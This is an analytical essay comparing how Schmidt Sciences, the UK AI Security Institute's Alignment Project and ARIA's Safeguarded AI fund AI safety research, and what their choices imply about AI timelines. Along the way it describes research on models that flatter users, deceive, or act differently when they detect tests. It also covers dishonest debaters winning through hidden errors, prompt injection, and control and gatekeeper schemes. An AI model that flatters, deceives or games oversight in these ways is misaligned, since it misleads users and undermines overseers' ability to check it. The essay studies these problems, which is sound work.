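Schmidt Sciences is easier to compare with Coefficient Giving than NSF is, because its AI safety programme concentrates on large language models and the agents built from them. Its priorities have also changed quickly. In September 2024 it would not fund research on catastrophic risk, but by early 2026 it was asking how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

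### Tests that outlast the models

The programme's first agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), was mostly about testing. Developers measure models with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but new models soon score too well for a benchmark to remain useful. A model's training data may also include the questions, so a high score can reflect memorisation instead of ability. Schmidt Sciences wanted general principles for designing tests that would keep working as the technology changed.

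It ruled out several other kinds of research, at least at first:

- catastrophic risk, such as AI systems that help to make biological weapons or spread copies of themselves
- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures, which it considered important engineering but not basic science
- new methods for making models safer, although it expected some to emerge from the research on testing
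- ethics, policy and governance, which it left to separate grants
- conventional formal verification, because it doubted that this could yet prove anything interesting about the largest models, and because ARIA planned to fund it

Leaving formal verification to ARIA is a clear case of gap-filling, so it is no guide to the funder's timelines.

### The first 27 awards

On 11 February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects sharing $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models.

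Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 27 project titles that appear to be these awards. Sorted by main topic, they look like this:

| Main topic | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and predicting their behaviour | 10 | Looking inside a model to detect whether it saw the test questions in training |
| Safety of AI agents | 10 | Making agents extremely reliable |
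| Guardrails, verification and changes to models | 4 | Eliminating harmful capabilities that persist from one generation of models to the next |
| Attacks and defences | 3 | Defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads |

Titles are a rough guide to content. Two projects outside the second row also mention agents, so someone else could reasonably count 12 there.

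The awards don't follow the agenda's exclusions very closely. One project is developing cybersecurity benchmarks, and another concerns formal verification, though of software rather than AI models. Many of the projects could be useful fairly soon, since developers can use a benchmark as soon as it is finished.

The announcement named three of the researchers: Yoshua Bengio of Mila (an AI institute in Quebec), Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) adds two professors at the University of Illinois. Bengio and Narayanan are known for very different views of how dangerous advanced AI will be, so Schmidt Sciences evidently didn't select researchers for agreement on that question.

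All five work at universities or, in Bengio's case, an academic institute. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* names nearly 60 people in the programme but doesn't give their employers, so a full count by type of institution would need more information. Schmidt Sciences also funds independent non-profits such as FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences among the organisation's main supporters for 2025, alongside Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

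### A faster round in 2025

A month after announcing the first awards, Schmidt Sciences opened a call on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer, often by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. The call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), asked for "swiftly conducted" research lasting 12 to 18 months. Applicants had about seven weeks to submit 500 words, and those who reached the second stage had the chance to show that they could start work quickly.

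Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects on this topic. Judging by their titles, five are about whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer, or is clear enough for people to monitor. Coefficient Giving has been looking for someone to start an organisation to improve this kind of monitoring. Another Schmidt project is about whether models behave differently when they know someone is watching. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do.

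The call had a short horizon by ordinary standards. But a funder could want to understand a new kind of model before developers replace it, so the short horizon isn't good evidence that Schmidt Sciences expected short AI timelines.

### The three aims of the 2026 agenda

Schmidt Sciences built its 2026 agenda for the Science of Trustworthy AI around misalignment and gave it three aims.

#### Characterising and forecasting misalignment

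Schmidt Sciences wants to know why models learn goals their developers didn't intend, and how to predict this before release. One of its questions concerns proxies. Suppose a company trains a model to be helpful by rewarding answers that users rate highly. Helpful answers usually get high ratings, so the model can do well in training by learning either to help or to win approval.

For example, when a user is proud of a bad business plan, a model that learned to help will point out the flaws, while one that learned to win approval will praise the plan. Schmidt Sciences asks whether researchers can detect the proxy goal inside the model, and whether they can design training that teaches the intended goal.

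#### Measurements and interventions that generalise

The second aim is to develop tests that predict how models will behave in real use, and safety methods that keep working in unfamiliar situations. One question is how to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real use. A model that has 10 million conversations a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day at that rate. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests, so researchers need ways to estimate the risk without waiting for a failure.

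#### Overseeing superhuman systems and groups of agents

The third aim covers AI systems whose work people can't check directly, and risks that arise when many systems interact. One question is which problems are hard to solve but easy to check, because a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger AI system on those. A sudoku is one example, since anyone can check a solution that took an expert an hour to find. A 20-year plan for a country's electricity grid is harder to check, because it might have flaws that nobody notices for a decade.

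Schmidt Sciences says that most research on this kind of oversight has been theoretical, but that models are now capable enough for meaningful experiments. It is considering grouping these projects to speed up the experimental work. Berger likewise wrote that better models had made safety experiments more productive.

Schmidt Sciences is a partner in a separate funding call about groups of AI agents that belong to different people or companies. The partners, who include Google DeepMind and ARIA, are offering up to $10 million in total, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

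### The pilot on deception

The 2026 interpretability pilot has a narrower goal. Schmidt Sciences wants methods for detecting when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true, and for changing the model so that this stops. For example, if a model recommended a medicine while its internal activity indicated that the medicine was unsafe, a good detector would flag the contradiction even if the user could not check the advice.

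Applicants' methods have to beat alternatives that don't look inside the model. For example, looking inside a model to detect lies is only useful if it catches more of them than questioning the model does. Schmidt Sciences is also interested in negative results, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently makes models more truthful than interpretability-based methods do. Such a result would support Shlegeris's doubts about how much the field has gained from mechanistic interpretability.

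According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the programme also plans a competition in which blue teams will have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is, while red teams work against them. This guards against detectors that work only on the kind of lie their inventors had in mind, a common weakness in such research.

The pilot is small, but Schmidt Sciences may invest far more if it finds signs of progress. Decisions on both the pilot and the main 2026 call were due in the summer. As of 20 September, the programme's website listed no awards from the main call, so for now we can compare Coefficient Giving's priorities only with what Schmidt Sciences asked for in 2026.

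### How close is this to Coefficient Giving's call?

The table sets the two Schmidt agendas beside the five groups of research in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call.

| Open Philanthropy's group | Schmidt Sciences in 2024 | Schmidt Sciences in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems, and better defences | Mostly excluded | Included where they test whether oversight works |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Deception was one of several behaviours to test for | Central to the main agenda and the pilot |
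| Internal workings of models | Not a separate topic | A separate pilot, and questions about how models represent goals |
| Theory and estimation methods | Included, especially predicting large models' behaviour from small ones | Included, especially rare failures and what models learn from training |
| Conceptual research and "moonshots" | No separate category | Ambitious technical projects preferred |

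The interests of Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy overlap much more in 2026 than in 2024. The Schmidt agenda now names control evaluations, one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas. Both funders also want oversight methods that would work on superhuman systems.

This convergence could mean that Schmidt Sciences now expects powerful AI sooner. The funder could also be responding to behaviour that researchers had begun to see in real models. Its 2026 agenda cites evidence of models that flatter users, deceive people and exploit flaws in their instructions. A funder that thought transformative AI was decades away would still have reason to study problems that already affect users.

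The two funders also share grantees and partners, which makes their agreement less informative. Besides funding FAR.AI, Schmidt Sciences has supported the AI Safety Fund, whose other backers include Jaan Tallinn and four AI companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Zhijing Jin, a Schmidt awardee, held an Open Philanthropy doctoral fellowship.

The two programmes still differ. Interactions between many agents are a major topic for Schmidt Sciences but not one of Open Philanthropy's five groups. Schmidt Sciences also emphasises the basic science of testing more, and warns applicants against proposing a benchmark without a good argument that it measures what it claims to. Companies can join its projects but can't lead them.

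Schmidt Sciences supports academics and non-profits because AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial incentives to do foundational work. Its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* similarly reserves the money for "work that markets would not otherwise do". Coefficient Giving also looks for gaps, but increasingly fills them by helping founders create organisations, whereas Schmidt Sciences mainly offers grants to researchers who already have somewhere to work.

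### Is Schmidt Sciences a longer-horizon funder?

Schmidt Sciences favours research that stays useful for a long time, but that doesn't mean it expects transformative AI to be far off. Two ways of testing AI systems, for example, might be equally valuable in each year they are in use. One is a quick benchmark that takes one year to build and is obsolete a year later. The other is a more principled method that takes two years to develop and lasts for ten. If neither has any value after transformative AI arrives, we can use the constant hazard from the earlier model to calculate the expected useful years of each.

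| Median timeline | Quick benchmark | Principled method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7 useful years | 2.5 useful years |
| 15 years | 0.9 useful years | 7.3 useful years |

The principled method is much better in both cases. Longer timelines increase its advantage, but a funder with short timelines would also choose it unless it took much longer to develop. We therefore can't infer much about Schmidt Sciences' timelines from a preference for durable research.

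Schmidt Sciences also commits money for shorter periods than its three-year maximum suggests. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that it pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts. Later gifts depend on progress and are not guaranteed. If each of the two renewals in a three-year project has a 90% chance, the project has an 81% chance of receiving all its money.

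This makes it harder to hire people for several years, a concern raised in one of the document's questions. Schmidt Sciences can pay for postdoctoral researchers or other essential staff several years in advance if a university requires it. Otherwise, a researcher with a three-year project has to show results every year, which may discourage work that produces nothing visible at first.

The programme's agendas, calls and announcements give no date or probability for transformative AI. In the 2025 announcement, Michael Belinsky, who leads the programme, justified it by saying that philanthropy, AI companies and governments all underfund the field. Eric Schmidt warned there that advanced systems might act against human values and interests, but he didn't say when. Even if he gives a forecast elsewhere, it doesn't establish what the programme's staff or outside reviewers believe when they choose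 projects.

Schmidt Sciences also runs AI2050, which funds a wider range of AI research. Schmidt Sciences asks the programme's fellows to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial. The date is part of a thought experiment, not a forecast, and the exercise works just as well if AI transforms society in 2030. In an earlier round, Schmidt Sciences funded the fellows for two years.

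## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government press release that announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, describes AI as developing "at breakneck speed". Yet the research agenda that UK AISI published with it opens with cryptography and complexity theory. The project is hard to explain if funders support theory mainly when they think they have plenty of time.

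### The agenda

UK AISI wanted research on how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is the aim of AI control, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides this work among eleven fields, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

| Field | What its researchers study |
|---|---|
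| Information theory and cryptography | How to communicate reliably, even with someone who may cheat |
| Computational complexity theory | How much time or memory it takes to solve or check a problem |
| Economic theory and game theory | How incentives affect behaviour |
| Probabilistic methods | How to reason about uncertain outcomes |
| Learning theory | What a system will learn from its training |
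| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | How to test systems that learn by trial and error, or prove things about them |
| Cognitive science | How people think and make mistakes |
| Interpretability | What happens inside AI models |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | How to measure what models do |
| Post-training and elicitation | How to adjust a trained model and bring out its full abilities |
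| AI control | How to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned |

The first five fields are mainly theoretical, whereas only two of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were in its theory group. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post by an outside reader, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". However, a list of fields doesn't show how a funder will divide its money.

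UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, so this is partly another case of gap-filling. Its staff's interests also shaped the list, which has more detail on subjects they or their collaborators had already worked on. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, favour methods with provable guarantees. Lincoln argues in a statement for UK AISI that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, which here means an AI system searching hard for a way around it.

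### How theory might help: the example of debate

Many of the agenda's alignment questions concern debate between two AI systems, a method meant to let a weaker judge reach a correct answer it couldn't work out alone.

Suppose a company's accounts list 1,048,576 payments, and an AI system reports their total. A judge has time to add a few numbers and look up one payment, but not to add up a million. A second AI system claims that the total is wrong. The first system must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the subtotals add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, and the second system points to it. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the dispute is over a single payment, which the judge looks up.

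If the first system reported the true total, it can give true subtotals every time, and the payment the judge looks up will match its claim. If it lied, it will lose to any opponent that can add correctly. The judge can therefore check the total of a million payments with 20 additions and one look-up.

Complexity theorists ask which questions a judge with limited time can settle correctly. A judge working alone can settle only what they can work out in that time. An untrusted adviser lets the judge also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If the question is whether a van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 miles, the adviser can produce a route and the judge can measure it. Two debaters let the judge settle harder questions, such as whether White can force a win from a given chess position within 30 moves. The debater who claims White can win plays White, the other plays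 Black, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

In the standard theory, limited time means a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a judge can settle alone form the class P. One adviser extends this to NP, and two debaters who play perfectly extend it to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with similarly limited memory but unlimited time. Most complexity theorists think PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. This reasoning comes from interactive proofs, an older idea in computer science.

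Real debaters don't play perfectly. Geoffrey Irving recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one that let a dishonest debater win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

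In the accounts example, this is like a second system that can detect that the total is false but can't calculate any subtotals, so it would have to choose at random which half to challenge each time. If only one payment were false, the system would have about a one in a million chance of reaching it.

Irving published a new version of debate six weeks before the Alignment Project opened, but in mid-2026 he still knew of no good solution to this problem. Complexity theorists might find rules that avoid it. Cognitive scientists could study a different weakness, the errors human judges make even when the argument is clear.

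Irving has a reason for doing theory even if time is short. Today's models can debate for only a couple of exchanges before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can debate for hours. Experiments on these models therefore reveal little about superintelligent debaters, but researchers can describe such debaters mathematically before anyone builds them. A funder with long timelines could wait to experiment on models that debate well. If timelines are short, that opportunity may never come, which makes theory more attractive if it can produce results quickly enough.

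### Money and applicants

The government launched the project with over £15 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for companies working on alignment. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

After reviewing the applications, Irving announced that about 100 were very promising, far more than the fund could afford, and appealed for another £13 million to £17 million. New partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government, then helped to add £12 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) confirms the new total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and reports 60 winning projects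 in eight countries.

About one applicant in 13 received a grant, but most of the 101 proposals that UK AISI shortlisted for the second stage succeeded. At the average of about £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. OpenAI's contribution alone was enough for about 12 more.

OpenAI did not choose those projects. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes OpenAI's money as paying for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. The company wanted to support conceptual and theoretical work that AI companies have no special advantage in doing, as well as research that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale as the company expects. AGI would probably take longer in that case, so the grant looks like a hedge by a company that also thinks AI may advance very quickly.

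At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the fund's £27 million is about $36 million, a little under a quarter of what Coefficient Giving, the largest EA funder, gave to technical AI safety in 2025 alone.

### Choosing the projects

Applicants had to meet UK AISI's standards for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team. Actionability meant having tangible outputs and a plausible route to making a difference. UK AISI accepted research papers as outputs, which made this standard easier for theorists to meet. It stated no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and longer-term effects.

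We can't tell how the selection board applied this neutrality to individual proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so the awards may not reflect a single set of priorities. Canada's AI safety institute, for example, funded four projects through its own research programme.

UK AISI describes the winners as coming from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Eight of the 60, sorted by their published descriptions, look like this:

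| Project | Discipline | Theory or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics | Theory |
| A mathematical model of how training produces dangerous misalignment | Management science and engineering | Theory |
| What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics | Probably theory |
| Making the results of training more predictable | Physics | Both |
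| Estimating the risk of rare failures | Statistics | Both |
| Correcting misaligned behaviour through continued training | Statistics | Mainly experiment |
| Whether models know when someone is testing them | Machine learning | Mainly experiment |
| LawZero's Scientist AI | Machine learning | Mainly experiment |

The second and third come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the fifth and sixth from Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute. Eight projects are too few to estimate how much of the money went to theory, especially since UK AISI picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio. Still, the awards clearly include the kind of mathematical work the agenda invited.

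The last project is from a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest, and it used an assessment panel independent of the staff who had helped applicants with their proposals.

#### Economics for AI systems

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that give people good incentives. They want to help developers and policymakers design such rules for AI systems.

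In part of the project, the economists hope to work out when erasing an AI system's memories improves its behaviour and what the drawbacks are. Developers can control what an AI system remembers, which employers can't do with workers. For instance, an overseer might erase an agent's memory of every safety test so that it can't learn to recognise the tests.

#### More predictable training

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will settle on. It is like a ball rolling through hills and losing energy to friction until it stops in some valley. Silverstein helped to develop an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy and so keeps moving. Physicists can calculate how likely such a ball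 is to be in each part of the landscape.

The researchers will test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The idea comes from theory, but if it works, developers could try it in their next training run.

#### Models that recognise tests

Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying whether models can tell they are being tested and behave better as a result. Their grant supports five people full-time for two years. They plan to release benchmarks, methods for detecting this awareness inside a model, and ways of reducing it. Other researchers could use these tools immediately, so an EA funder with very short timelines would also have good reason to support the project.

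### What officials said about pace

At the launch, Irving said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said advanced systems were already outperforming people in some areas. Nora Ammann of ARIA took a somewhat longer view and expected the challenges of alignment to define the next decade of AI adoption.

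None of them gave a date for transformative AI. The government also wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more, which it hoped would bring economic growth and better public services. Those benefits don't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

Better evidence of what the staff who ran the project believed comes from later. Irving told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that he thought superintelligence could arrive within two or three years and that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. By then he and others from UK AISI's alignment team had left to start Resolution. They may have been less worried when they wrote the agenda in 2025, though Irving's remark at the launch suggests he was already concerned about time.

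The Alignment Project is therefore a poor example of how a funder with long timelines behaves. It fits better with the view that people with short timelines can support theoretical research, provided they think other funders have neglected it or experiments can't answer their questions.

### The second round that didn't open

By August 2026, UK AISI no longer expected to hold the second round it had planned for that summer. It gave no reason on the project's website. The first round had used the whole £27 million, so another would have needed new money. The departures to Resolution may also have left too few people to run it.

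The change mattered most to the 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded, after spending three or four weeks improving their proposals with help from a UK AISI researcher. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in a later round. They may be able to apply for other academic grants that UK AISI expects to offer, but it has not promised that those will cover the same theoretical subjects.

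## ARIA's Safeguarded AI before and after its change of course

ARIA is the only public funder in this comparison that has changed a programme and given shorter AI timelines as a reason. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research, about 30% of Safeguarded AI's £59 million budget, because AI was advancing faster than its programme director had expected. It later prioritised cybersecurity over the power grids and other physical systems it had planned to work on. Because the same agency ran the programme throughout, this is the closest we have to a before-and-after test of how beliefs about timelines affect a funder's portfolio.

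### The gatekeeper

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He proposed letting a powerful AI system act only when a "gatekeeper" has confirmed that its actions will be safe.

ARIA (2024) gave balancing an electricity grid as an example. Supply has to match demand at every moment, or the frequency of the current drifts and equipment starts to disconnect. Suppose an AI system proposes to turn down a gas power station for the next hour and draw on batteries instead. The gatekeeper would need three things to check this plan:

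- a world model, which describes mathematically how the grid behaves and how much wind and demand might vary
- a specification, which defines what counts as safe, such as a chance below one in a million that the frequency leaves the range of 49.5 to 50.5 hertz
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model

If the proof is valid, the grid follows the plan. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system came up with the plan, or on whether the system is trustworthy. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so people can use an AI system they don't trust to search for one.

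Ordinary testing can reveal failures, but it can't provide this kind of assurance, because a system that passes every test may still fail in a situation the testers never tried.

### The 2024 programme

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection.

The "scaffolding" area would build the mathematical language and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. It was a response to people who think nobody can formally define safety in the real world. The machine learning area would adapt existing frontier models to help write world models, search for proofs and control complex systems. This was meant to show that AI with proven safety properties could compete with ordinary AI. The applications area would show that organisations would use such AI. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted a demonstration in at least one field where full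 deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

One secure British organisation would do the machine learning and keep most of its methods secret. ARIA worried that a method for making AI meet any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. The scaffolding would be open to everyone.

ARIA also said how long its research might take to produce results, which few of the other funders have done. It said the research might open up new approaches to safety in 3 to 10 years, and contrasted this with UK AISI's more direct work on policy.

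The thesis also mentions a longer period, the wait until the world has adequate defences against rogue AI. Dalrymple hoped that rival AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers during that time. They would be more likely to agree if the wait was short and they could still make money in the meantime. ARIA illustrated this with a simple game between two rivals. If the wait was 30 years and they could earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, neither would want to cooperate. ARIA thought people saw the choice this way in 2024. If a successful programme persuaded them that the figures were 13 years and 6%, each rival would have reason to cooperate as long as it expected the other to do the same.

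ARIA's original plan set a target of less than 15 years for how long rivals might agree to hold back. This figure is not a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expected dangerous AI within five years could propose the same agreement, so the plan isn't good evidence that ARIA had long timelines.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The general framework behind the programme comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The paper ranks versions of each part of the gatekeeper by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

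| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level | ARIA's 2024 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: experts audit a model of causes and effects | 5: none needed, because safety holds in every possible world | 2 to 4 |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: people write rules for a limited kind of safety | 7: everything people might want, in every context | Not given |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: a check that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 7 to 9 |

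ARIA relaxed its aims slightly during 2024. It began to accept methods whose estimates only approach the right answer with more computing time. It also changed the thesis's subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design".

#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A proof about a model is only as useful as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much protection is left if the model may be wrong. If the probability that the model is wrong in any one step is at most ε, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

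If the grid model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in each half-hour, the guarantee is 99.5% over a day but only 17% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest proving safety over limited periods, and monitoring the real system so that the backup controller can take over if the model's predictions fail. The backup helps only if the monitor detects the error in time.

Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, the grid model might give demand as a range of 30 to 36 gigawatts, and the verifier would then approve only plans that are safe across the whole range. It would also reject some plans that would have worked. Ammann accepts this drawback in another example, where a test for DNA that could help a virus enter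 human cells would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

Cautious limits are much harder to set for people than for power stations. One commenter asked how anyone could put sound limits on human psychology, which a highly capable AI system might exploit. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but she recommends it for grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

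The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work that would leave. ARIA's original plan depended on the answer because it assumed gatekeepers would let rivals earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. But people might not be able to understand or audit an AI system's predictions, and the gatekeeper needs a model that people can trust.

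#### Who writes the specification?

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Under a sample rule from ARIA, an AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

If a grid controller cuts power to one district to prevent a national blackout and a patient there is harmed, the rule counts this as a failure, even if the blackout would have harmed hundreds of others. A grid operator might reasonably want a different rule, and mathematics can't settle which is better. ARIA planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to study how the people affected could decide such questions together.

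A specification can also be a poor proxy for what people care about, and a powerful AI system may exploit the difference. Ammann suggests writing narrow rules for each application and using AI to look for cases the rules miss. She also points out that other safety methods have the same problem, and that a formal specification at least lets outsiders see the rules and object to them. This is an advantage, but it depends on someone noticing the mistake.

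### What happened in November 2025

By late 2025, applications for the £18 million machine learning award were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had also found that the models exceeded expectations.

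Dalrymple now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the selection immediately. He hadn't realised this was possible so close to the application deadline. The chief executive agreed during a call, and ARIA cancelled the award.

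The programme's change of direction therefore began with one person's forecast and needed only a few colleagues' agreement, as we would expect at an agency that gives its programme managers wide freedom.

Dalrymple wanted to broaden the scaffolding into a general toolkit for proving properties of software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with formally verified security properties. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly rely on the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, so such a firewall could protect them from AI-assisted attacks.

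He gave two reasons for choosing this kind of application. First, "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" meant the programme had to be useful sooner, and researchers get feedback much faster in information technology. Second, people would need better tools to oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research tasks.

A few months later, ARIA also cancelled its planned funding call for physical applications. Existing projects would continue to their scheduled end, and a few might receive extensions. ARIA explained that it could no longer assume that AI with dangerous uses would remain unavailable to the public. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can use an equally powerful system without one, so it made sense to strengthen the likely targets of an attack.

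### The 2026 thesis

In May 2026, Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis. In it, ARIA gives a second reason for the change besides faster AI progress: timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA could have reached this judgement about politics without changing its AI timelines.

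| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mainly for proving that AI can control physical systems safely | A broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one secure organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, then physical systems and scientific models |
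| Route to wider impact | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Stronger defences, and tools that others can build on |

ARIA still describes its work on theory and infrastructure as "long-horizon technical bets". The theorists are looking for a common mathematical language that can describe many kinds of system, including ones that mix software, physical processes and chance. ARIA compares the most ambitious version of this language to the relational model, Edgar Codd's theory of how to organise data, which was published in 1970 and still underlies many databases.

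The infrastructure teams are designing software for large numbers of AI agents. One aim is a database that can reject new claims that lack a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could explore different proofs without waiting for one another.

ARIA is also interested in certificates, which can establish that a system is safe without anyone having to examine everything it might do. A marble rolling in a bowl gradually loses energy to friction, so we know it will come to rest without calculating its path. For some systems, engineers can find a quantity that behaves like the marble's energy. Finding one is much harder for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but AI may be able to do it, and a simple program could then check the result.

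The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA expects the most important applications to come later, from outsiders using the programme's tools. It hasn't given a date for transformative AI, but one of its open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Programme directors with fixed terms

The programme is limited by its director's term as well as its end date. ARIA usually appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). They have to design a programme, fund it and show progress in that time. ARIA intends the time limit to create urgency and make directors cut projects that aren't working. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, had a similar fixed term at DARPA and says it "forces you to be decisive".

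This time limit is institutional, because a director's term would be just as short if everyone at ARIA expected transformative AI in 2080. Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in 2026 after almost three years, about the length of a normal term. If ARIA had already decided to end the programme in late 2027, the programme had about 25 months left when he cancelled the machine learning award. That is little time to get a new kind of controller into a working power grid, so even a director with very long AI timelines might have looked for a quicker demonstration.

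But the fixed terms can't fully explain the change, since ARIA already had them when it chose the original plan. More likely, they made Dalrymple quicker to act once he had changed his mind about AI progress.

### Did the portfolio change as the model predicts?

Faster AI progress affected the portfolio in several ways, and only some of them have to do with running out of time.

The move to cybersecurity is what the payoff-lag model predicts when timelines shorten. ARIA gives no median timeline, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a grid project needs six years to become useful and a verified firewall needs two. If Dalrymple's median timeline fell from ten years to four, the grid project's chance of being ready in time would fall from 66% to 35%, and the firewall's from 87% to 71%. To compete, the grid project would have to be worth twice as much as the firewall, up from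 1.3 times. Dalrymple gave a similar reason for the move.

Gap-filling better explains the decision to cut the machine learning award. Dalrymple lost interest in the work because AI companies were likely to do it anyway, and a funder that thought transformative AI was 30 years away would have had the same reason to cancel. The work was also not especially slow, and better AI might have made it faster.

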